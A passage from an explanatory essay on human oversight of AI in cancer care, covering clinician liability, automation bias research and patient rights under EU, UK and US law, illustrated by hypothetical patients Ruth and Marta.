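The order in which the radiologist reads the scan and sees the AI's result also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a similar case, where the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing that result.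 Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then face unnecessary tests and worry.

Whenever the AI gave a warning in either experiment, it was correct, so the experiments don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested both accepting and rejecting advice, in scenarios where an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care. Doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard care, but got no similar protection from rejecting advice to give unusual care.

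*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, as warning that doctors may face negligence claims if they reject an algorithm's good advice and become a "liability sink" if they follow its bad advice. The developer is harder to hold responsible, because software on its own probably falls outside the English law that makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products.

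These pressures mostly push oncologists towards treatment. If an oncologist withholds chemotherapy that the software recommended and the cancer returns, the oncologist will seem to have ignored a warning, whereas nerve damage from the chemotherapy will look like a known side effect of a recommended treatment. The pressures therefore work most strongly against patients who suspect that the software recommends treatment too readily.

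Some doctors want protection from liability for AI mistakes. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that increasingly sophisticated AI is making it less clear what counts as negligence. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association wants physicians, developers and healthcare organisations each to be responsible for their own part. Shielding doctors completely would make it legally safer for them to overrule the software, but would give them less reason to check it. Dividing responsibility seems better, provided that a reviewer who checks carefully and disagrees isn't worse off than one who approves the decision without checking.

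Lam, Nunez Duffourc and colleagues also discussed how to divide liability in a 2026 *Nature* article on who is accountable when physicians and AI work together. Yu, who cites the article, thinks accountability is essential but wants hospitals to also ask what they should do before anything goes wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen (2026) set out four conditions for meaningful oversight in *npj Digital Medicine*: epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

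Ruth's reviewer would need to know which facts the software used and how often it is wrong. The reviewer would also need the original pathology report, enough time to read it, and permission to change the plan without asking the colleague who made it. Any change must then take effect. If the reviewer corrects the tumour size in a letter but the software keeps using the old figure, the same recommendation will appear at Ruth's next appointment.

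A weakness in any of these undermines the rest. Suppose the reviewer has the necessary information in 80% of cases, and in 70% of those has time to find the mistake. Suppose the reviewer then acts on it 90% of the time, and the correction takes effect in 95% of those cases. The chance that the review fixes a mistake is

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48

These figures are invented. None of them looks alarming alone, but together they mean that more than half of the mistakes would get through. The hospital would gain most by giving reviewers more time. If reviewers always had enough, the chance of stopping a mistake would rise to about 68%, whereas making every correction take effect would raise it only to about 50%.

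Hospitals often divide the ability to notice a problem, control over the decision, and responsibility for the document among different people. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* examines the discharge of newborns, where someone may notice and report a problem but have no control over the final decision. A professional can remain responsible for a document without having the knowledge or time to verify what the AI drafted.

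*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that a hospital should specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it, and how the reviewer documents the result. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a signature is weak evidence that a review met these requirements. This literature review of AI in nursing found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

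### Remedies that researchers have tested

An independent first reading reduces anchoring, but it doesn't make reviewers better at telling good advice from bad. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

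A first reading also doesn't stop reviewers from changing their minds. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, and they still abandoned about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. A first reading does record what the reviewer thought beforehand, so that someone can ask about the change. It may also reduce the blame for disagreeing, if real jurors behave like the mock ones. But it takes time, which reviewers are already short of.

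Warnings on the advice itself have had some success. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

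The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't show which helped. The lights also depend on the other models detecting the mistake. Those models might well detect an error inserted by a researcher but share one that the first model made naturally, because all four learned from similar texts. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then have the effect that CORA's citations seem to have had.

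Explanations have a poorer record of helping clinicians catch mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and others, who found that physicians agreed more often with a diagnosis when a language model explained it, even though the explanations contained serious errors. Ruth has good reasons to want an explanation, but her reviewer shouldn't treat a persuasive explanation as a check on the recommendation.

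### Green's objection

If reviewers miss so many mistakes, requiring a review might do harm by making a bad system look safe. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the reviewers.

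Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

He was writing about government, but others have made similar arguments about hospitals. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that American and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls this kind of oversight "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning the output properly. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to use each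 recommendation safely.

One reply is that human oversight can be made to work. Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions around distrust of overseers too. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to build the four conditions into a system from purchase. This position is closer to Green's than it first appears, because a hospital that took the conditions seriously would have to test its reviewers and stop using the software if they kept failing.

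Another reply is that approving a system in advance can't catch every kind of mistake. Green's procedure might well have exposed the algorithm that used cost as a measure of need. But it wouldn't catch the error in Ruth's tumour size, because somebody typed that figure in after the hospital had approved the software. Only a person looking at her case is likely to find that error.

Ruth can also make the reviewer's job much easier. In the experiments with planted mistakes, clinicians had to work out which advice was wrong without a patient to help them. If Ruth says her surgeon told her the tumour measured 23 millimetres, the reviewer knows which figure to check and can do it in a minute.

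## What rights do patients have in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Ruth has told the hospital that her tumour measured 23 millimetres, and she wants an oncologist to look at her case again. Most oncologists would agree to do so. If hers refuses, the obvious EU provision to turn to is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The lawmakers' examples were online credit applications and automated recruitment, so applying the article to a cancer clinic is not straightforward.

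### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on what EU law means.)

A lender turned down a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

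The CJEU ruled that the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew strongly on it and almost always refused a loan when it was too low. If the score weren't a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain it to applicants, and lenders generally couldn't, because they didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

A credit score is a prediction, like Ruth's 20% chance of recurrence. If her oncologist draws strongly on the 20%, a court might treat the prediction as a decision under Article 22, even though the oncologist prescribes the drugs.

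The comparison isn't perfect, because the Court's worry about a gap depended partly on SCHUFA and the lender being separate organisations. A hospital usually runs the software and treats the patient, so it can't say that somebody else made the decision. An outside laboratory that calculates a recurrence score from a tumour sample and sends it to the hospital would be more like SCHUFA.

### The cancer clinic at each level of automation

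Chemotherapy significantly affects a patient, and so does a recommendation against it. The requirement that the decision be solely automated is harder to meet.

If the software read the pathology report, chose chemotherapy and booked the infusion without anyone's approval, Article 22 would apply. Hospitals don't treat breast cancer this way, but the article would also cover a pump that sets insulin doses by itself.

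When a test is partly automated, Article 22 can protect some patients who have it and not others. Suppose software reads the lymph nodes that surgeons remove with a tumour, and sends only doubtful slides to a pathologist. Marta's slides are doubtful, so a pathologist examines them. The software classifies Ruth's as clear, so nobody examines them. If the result affects Ruth's treatment, Article 22 probably protects her but not Marta. Although Marta's case is more difficult, she already has the human review that Ruth would have to request.

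When the software only advises, the patient's rights depend on what the oncologist does with the advice. Van Kolfschooten reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, expects human involvement to be meaningful, which means the person must be competent and have the authority to change the decision. An oncologist who reads the pathology report, asks Marta about her work and then agrees with the software easily meets that standard, but one who just reads the recommendation off the screen and books the infusion probably doesn't.

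### How much must the oncologist do?

Most consultations fall between those two, and van Kolfschooten leaves open how much a clinician's involvement must influence the decision. SCHUFA doesn't answer that question. Everyone in the case agreed that the scoring was automated, and once the Court had called the score itself a decision, it didn't need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had considered the application.

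Van Kolfschooten thinks the ruling favours a broad reading of Article 22. Advice about whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial could count as a decision, for example, even if a health professional makes the final selection. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had argued that a person's final say doesn't matter if the automated output has a decisive influence. But van Kolfschooten also accepts that clinicians don't necessarily follow software blindly, and that an advisory tool's effect on treatment is less obvious than a credit score's effect on a loan. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, is a reason to look closely at what the clinician did, but it doesn't prove that any particular clinician failed to exercise judgment.

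A court could look at how often oncologists follow the software, since the lenders' nearly automatic refusals helped persuade the Court in SCHUFA. A high rate would be weaker evidence in a hospital, however. Oncologists who followed the recommendation in 97 of 100 cases may have accepted it without thinking, or they may have read all 100 pathology reports and agreed because the software was good. It would be more useful to know whether they opened the reports, how long they spent on them, and whether they could have changed the plan.

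A patient will struggle to get that information. In a review of European law and practice, Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, note that the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. These logs might show when an oncologist opened a recommendation and how quickly they accepted it. But if a patient's cancer returns after three years, the hospital may have already deleted them.

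Under current law, Article 22 probably doesn't apply if an oncologist really considers the case. Santangelo and colleagues similarly observe that decision support may not be solely automated when a clinician is meaningfully involved. A patient with a careful oncologist therefore has fewer rights under this article than a patient with a careless one. That makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that a person considers the case, but it doesn't help Marta, whose oncologist may have considered everything and still given too little weight to her fingers.

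### Exceptions and health data

If Article 22 does apply, the hospital needs an exception. The CJEU called the article a prohibition in principle, so a hospital that automates these decisions without an exception breaks the law even if no patient invokes it.

There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Decisions that use health data must also meet a further condition. As the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains, automated processing of sensitive data is lawful only with the person's express consent or where it is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. Processing on public-interest grounds also needs a basis in law. A private clinic therefore couldn't automate the choice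 of chemotherapy just because the patient had signed a contract for treatment.

Unless legislation authorises the system, the hospital needs Ruth's explicit consent before software alone decides on her chemotherapy. This consent is separate from her consent to the drugs. For fully automated decisions, the requirement is close to what Ploug and Holm wanted, a right to refuse the algorithm.

Van Kolfschooten doubts that such consent protects patients much in practice. Consent under the GDPR requires a real choice, but patients depend on their doctors and may not understand a complicated system. The GDPR also doesn't require the hospital to offer another way to get treatment. Ruth could argue that her consent isn't valid if the only alternative is no care at all. If she won, the hospital would have to stop using the automated process for her, but she would still need someone to treat her.

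### What Ruth could demand

When a hospital relies on consent or a contract to make an automated decision, the patient has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that legislation authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

These rights apply after the software has made its decision, when a robot or an insulin pump may already have hurt the patient. Van Kolfschooten points out that a patient can ask for a person to intervene in an automated decision, but not for a person to decide instead of the software. She also has the right to express her point of view, but nobody has to act on it. Ruth is in a better position because she can ask before her chemotherapy starts.

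Other parts of the GDPR may help her more, because they apply whether the software or an oncologist makes the decision. Under Article 15 she can get a copy of her data, and under Article 16 she can have inaccurate data corrected. A correction wouldn't require the oncologist to reconsider the chemotherapy, but it would be hard to justify keeping a plan that relied on the wrong measurement.

Article 21 also gives people a right to object to some uses of their data for reasons connected with their own situation. The right applies where the hospital relies on a public task or a legitimate interest rather than, say, consent. If a patient objects, the hospital must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Ruth might argue that nobody has tested the software on women of her background. A patient who dislikes AI in general would have a weaker case. A hospital could reply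 that it needs the software to treat the patient safely.

### The right to an explanation

A patient who wants to contest a decision first needs to know how the software reached it. Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people that it does so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant the organisation had to explain each individual result.

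In February 2025 the Court largely answered that question in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If the company believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

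An explanation of this kind would be very useful to Ruth. If the hospital told her that the software had used a tumour size of 32 millimetres, and that 23 millimetres would have reduced the predicted risk from 20% to 12%, she would see the mistake at once. Marta's data are correct, so she would need to know that the software recommends chemotherapy whenever the risk is above 15%. That threshold is arguably one of the principles the hospital would have to explain, since without it she couldn't understand why a 20% risk led to a recommendation of chemotherapy.

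But the ruling covers only fully automated decisions. If an oncologist had properly considered the recommendation, the ruling would not require the hospital to explain how the software worked.

Article 86 of the AI Act could have filled this gap. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them. This right applies even if a person made the decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

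However, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes some uses in health care, such as emergency triage, but medical devices count as high-risk under Article 6(1), which concerns products that already have their own safety rules. Van Kolfschooten therefore concludes that the right doesn't cover decisions made with AI medical devices. This exclusion follows from how the Act classifies products, but it's hard to justify from a patient's point of view. A job applicant can get an explanation under Article 86 if a recruitment algorithm contributed to their rejection, but a woman can't get one if similar software contributed to a recommendation that she have chemotherapy.

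### Human oversight under the AI Act

The breast cancer software would almost certainly be high-risk under the AI Act. Santangelo and colleagues explain that the medical device rules put software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, which in practice makes it high-risk.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard the output, reverse it or stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to competent staff.

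These duties resemble the conditions for a useful review, but they don't give Ruth a right to demand one. A hospital could train its oncologists, buy software with a clear override button and still refuse to reopen her case. If the oversight was inadequate, she could complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but it would examine the hospital's compliance, not decide whether she should have chemotherapy.

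The duties also don't apply to medical devices yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital laws on AI and data. The AI package, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in the summer of 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI medical devices, a year later than originally planned. Wendehorst (2026), in *Making Simplification and Improvement Come True*, supported most of the Commission's plans but called the delay regrettable, since the high-risk provisions are the core of the Act.

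According to Santangelo and colleagues, AI medical devices remain high-risk under the Act after the Omnibus, but until August 2028 only the medical device rules govern whether they meet the required standards. In December 2025 the Commission had separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements wouldn't apply directly. If lawmakers adopted that change, human oversight of the breast cancer software would depend on what they later wrote into the device rules.

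Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This covers a patient who types her symptoms into a hospital chatbot, but not one whose oncologist consults software and then talks to her.

### The plan to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's data package would change Article 22. At present, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The proposed text would allow an organisation to make such decisions only if it meets one of three conditions. These are the same as the present exceptions, except that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

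CPME, which represents national medical associations across Europe, called for deleting the whole change in its *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026). It argued that the change would turn a prohibition into a permission and weaken people's rights. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, makes a similar criticism in *Beyond Simplification*. It accepts that the new wording might look like a stylistic change, but thinks the wording would encourage people to treat automated decisions as normal.

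The wording matters less than these critics suggest, because a rule that an organisation may automate a decision only under certain conditions still forbids it otherwise. The change to the contract test is more serious. EDRi argues that a company could design a service around automation and then claim that the design made automation necessary. Supporters in industry consider the new test a useful clarification. They have a point, because a strict test might leave the contract exception almost unused, since a person could in theory make almost any decision that software makes.

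Under the Commission's proposal, patients would lose less than borrowers or job applicants. It would replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and keep the stricter rule for health data in the fourth. Ruth's hospital would still need her explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest, before it could leave the decision to software. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision in the third paragraph would also stay.

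The rewrite may be dropped anyway. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have removed the change to Article 22 from an early draft of its version. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarises the GDPR changes in that text and lists no change to Article 22. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Council still wants to leave the article unchanged.

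Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that the Council was weakening the whole reform by cutting the binding text, expanding the explanatory recitals and leaving more to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. If Article 22 stays as it is, regulators and courts will continue to decide what counts as meaningful human involvement.

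The Council's text isn't law, and the original Article 22 still applies as of December 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported in October that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, which it must do before the final negotiations.

### Italy and France

Some countries have stricter rules than the EU on telling patients about AI. According to Santangelo and colleagues, Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. The same law leaves the treatment decision to the doctor. An Italian oncologist would therefore have to tell Ruth about the software even if the oncologist had used it only for advice.

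Since its bioethics law of 2021, France has had a narrower rule for medical devices whose algorithms have learned from large amounts of data. A health professional who uses one for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must make sure the patient knows about it and, where relevant, about the interpretation it produced. A French patient should therefore hear about the 20% as well as the software. The rule wouldn't cover a program whose developers had written every step by hand.

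Both rules let patients find out that there is something to contest, but neither requires the hospital to offer an assessment without AI. Santangelo and colleagues think that patients should be able to ask for a human-only assessment and that hospitals shouldn't penalise anyone who declines an AI pathway. They also propose that when the software, the clinician and the patient disagree, a capable patient's informed choice should prevail, as long as it is clinically reasonable. Marta's choice to decline chemotherapy would easily meet that condition.

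### Consent in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, Marta's best protection comes from consent law rather than data protection law. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't warn her, partly out of a belief that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

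The Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

The second part of that test applies to Marta. If her oncologist knows that she repairs watches, nerve damage in the fingers is a material risk for her, even if it would matter little to someone else. The oncologist must discuss it with her even if the software's threshold already takes nerve damage into account, because the developers never asked Marta how much it matters to her. An oncologist who just reads out the recommendation and books the infusion has probably failed in this duty, even if the prediction was accurate.

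It is less clear whether a doctor must disclose the use of AI itself. *Montgomery* concerned the risks of a treatment, and software that estimates a recurrence risk isn't a treatment. Still, if nobody had tested the software on women like Ruth, she could reasonably argue that this made the benefit of chemotherapy uncertain and that her oncologist should have told her.

A patient would find it harder to argue that the hospital had to offer an assessment without AI. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that deciding which alternatives are reasonable is a matter of professional judgement. A doctor doesn't have to offer an option they consider unreasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports them. If oncologists came to regard working without the software as poor practice, a patient's preference wouldn't make it a reasonable alternative.

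### Refusing AI analysis of a sample

The same problem arises in the laboratory, where a patient in England may be able to refuse AI analysis of her tissue but can't insist that a pathologist examine it instead. Participants in workshops held by Redrup Hill and colleagues disagreed about whether she should have a choice at all.

Pathologists and software developers warned against treating AI differently from other complicated technology. They argued that laboratories already choose how to process slides without telling patients, so it was unclear why patients needed special information about AI. Some of the legal and ethics experts thought focusing on choice might be unethical when resources were limited. "The NHS is not designed for choice," one said. Others worried about patients who distrust AI and may one day have no other way to get a result.

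The argument about existing practice is weaker if the AI decides that no pathologist will look at the slide. A patient may not care which stain the laboratory uses, but she could reasonably care whether anyone has checked for cancer.

The data protection experts also said that patients might have to give explicit consent to solely automated analysis. At the time, it was unclear whether an AI tool's report counted as a "decision" under the UK's version of the GDPR. The SCHUFA ruling, issued nine months after Redrup Hill and colleagues published their article, suggests that it can. Because the UK had already left the EU, British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

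### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the United Kingdom with new rules, which have applied since February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs one of the three old exceptions and can generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects if it provides safeguards.

Health data remain under tighter control. A hospital can use them to make a significant, solely automated decision only if the patient has given explicit consent, or if the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A UK hospital that wanted software alone to decide on chemotherapy would therefore face much the same obstacles as one in the EU.

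If it overcame them, it would have to give the patient information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are close to those in the EU and, like them, don't apply if an oncologist was meaningfully involved.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a signature alone doesn't take a decision outside the rules. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health. An oncologist who relied on the 20% and little else would have a weak case for claiming meaningful involvement. UK ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, a question that van Kolfschooten expects European courts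 to settle case by case.

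## What rights do patients have in the United States?

Federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The closest rules are in state privacy laws such as Virginia's, which let people opt out of profiling that contributes to significant decisions, including decisions to provide or deny health care. But those laws exempt information protected by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which includes nearly everything in a hospital's records. Patients have to rely on older law about consent and records, and on a growing number of state laws about medical AI. Most of the newer laws protect the clinician's judgement or require notice, and few give the patient a way to object.

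### Informed refusal

Marta could refuse chemotherapy anywhere in the country. State courts have recognised for more than a century that a competent adult can decline treatment, and in *Cruzan* (1990) the US Supreme Court assumed that the Constitution protects that choice.

Marta's oncologist would also have to explain the risks of refusing treatment, a duty that lawyers call informed refusal. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a California doctor offered Rena Truman a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer, but never told her the risks of declining it. She died of cervical cancer at 30. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose the material risks of refusing a recommended test. Marta's oncologist should therefore tell her that her risk of recurrence would be about 6 percentage points higher without chemotherapy.

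It is less clear how this applies to a patient who refuses the software. By the reasoning in *Truman*, an oncologist who thinks the software gives a better estimate should explain to the patient what she would lose by declining it. But the case doesn't entitle the patient to an equally good assessment without the software.

State law partly determines whether the oncologist has to mention the software. In roughly half the states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. In most of the others, they must disclose what a reasonable doctor would, so if few oncologists mention their software, a patient will struggle to prove that hers should have.

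Even California, which uses the patient's standard, doesn't guarantee that a patient will be told the prediction. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), the family of a man who had died of pancreatic cancer argued that his doctors should have told him the survival statistics. The state's Supreme Court declined to require doctors to disclose such figures when seeking consent, and left juries to decide whether a doctor had disclosed enough.

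A patient who sues must also show that the missing information would have changed the decision. Most states judge this by what a reasonable person in the patient's position would have done. That test makes the case harder for Marta, who repairs watches for a living and minds nerve damage more than most people do. Her lawyer would have to persuade the jury that her job is part of her position.

Ruth's problem is easier to fix. Under HIPAA she can get a copy of her records and ask the hospital to correct the tumour size. The hospital normally has 60 days to act, so with chemotherapy about to start she would do better to tell her oncologist directly. HIPAA also lets her ask the hospital to restrict how it uses her data for treatment, which could keep the data out of the software, but the hospital doesn't have to agree.

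### California's protection for clinicians

California's Assembly Bill 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, protects the oncologist more than the patient. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

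The law covers AI that produces either a prediction or a recommendation, so a hospital couldn't avoid it by showing the oncologist only the 20%. It might not cover a simple formula, however. The July version of the bill, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), expressly included scores derived from statistical modelling, but the final version covers only "an artificial intelligence system".

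The April version of the bill would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a professional actually exercised independent judgement when approving one, according to the Medical Board of California's May analysis. The final law protects only the professional's ability to exercise that judgement. If an oncologist books an infusion on the software's recommendation without assessing it, the hospital can reply that the oncologist was free to disagree. The patient could argue that the software had in effect made the decision independently, but the oncologist's signature would make this hard to prove.

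The weaker wording has some merit, because a hospital can give its oncologists time, access to the pathology report and permission to override, but it can't easily prove what each of them was thinking. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, which protects clinicians who fear their employer's software. A hospital that disciplined oncologists for overriding the software would probably break the law.

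Marta benefits only if her oncologist agrees with her rather than with the software, because the hospital can't make the oncologist follow the threshold. The section gives patients no right to an explanation, a review or a second opinion. Medical boards enforce the section against physicians, so Marta could complain to a board, but as with the EU's AI Act, a complaint wouldn't reopen her case.

A second California bill, AB 2575, would address some of the pressure on clinicians to agree with software. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, it would let health workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner if an employer retaliated against them for overriding software. It would also stop a hospital or developer from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden a harmful output. The bill was still before the state Senate on 28 August, according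 to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). A bill in the US Senate would also protect clinicians who override AI, but not from malpractice claims over the override (BillTrack50, 2025), so a patient could still sue a clinician who carelessly overrode good advice.

### Notice and consent

Many state laws require only that someone tell the patient about the AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital or clinic uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human provider (Mondaq, 2026), unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

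Like the EU's rule on chatbots, that law wouldn't help Ruth, because her oncologist talks to her in person. The Medical Board of California notes that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients they use AI. Another California law, AB 489, forbids AI systems from implying that they are licensed professionals, so it addresses deception rather than a patient's right to refuse.

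A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, requires more. Practitioners who use AI to suggest a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record must tell the patient. An oncologist in Texas would have to mention the breast cancer software, much as one in Italy would. The patient could then ask about the software, but the law gives her no right to an assessment without it.

Illinois comes closer to protecting a patient's right to object, though only in therapy. Its 2025 law, HB 1806, prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may generate treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. A therapist who wants to use AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and obtain consent, which the client can withdraw.

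The Illinois law comes close to giving patients a right to refuse the software. A therapist can easily respect that right, because the therapist is in the room anyway and can take notes by hand. A cancer clinic that relies on software to estimate recurrence would find it much harder. The Illinois law may also be easier to justify because the conversation in therapy is itself the treatment, whereas an oncologist's software doesn't replace the chemotherapy.

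### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach to Illinois. A 2024 law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular state rules for a company's trial if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The first medical trial was with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

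The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The state's licensing division agreed not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline doctors merely for lending their names to these renewals if they don't deal with the patient directly. The agreement also adjusts several telehealth rules, including the rule that a provider must give patients their medical records. Doctronic promised to log every step of each decision, and privacy law still applies, but the agreement itself doesn't promise patients a copy of the log.

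The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label, and the software checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it refers her to a physician.

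The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the renewal goes out first and a physician checks it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. (Some accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case.)

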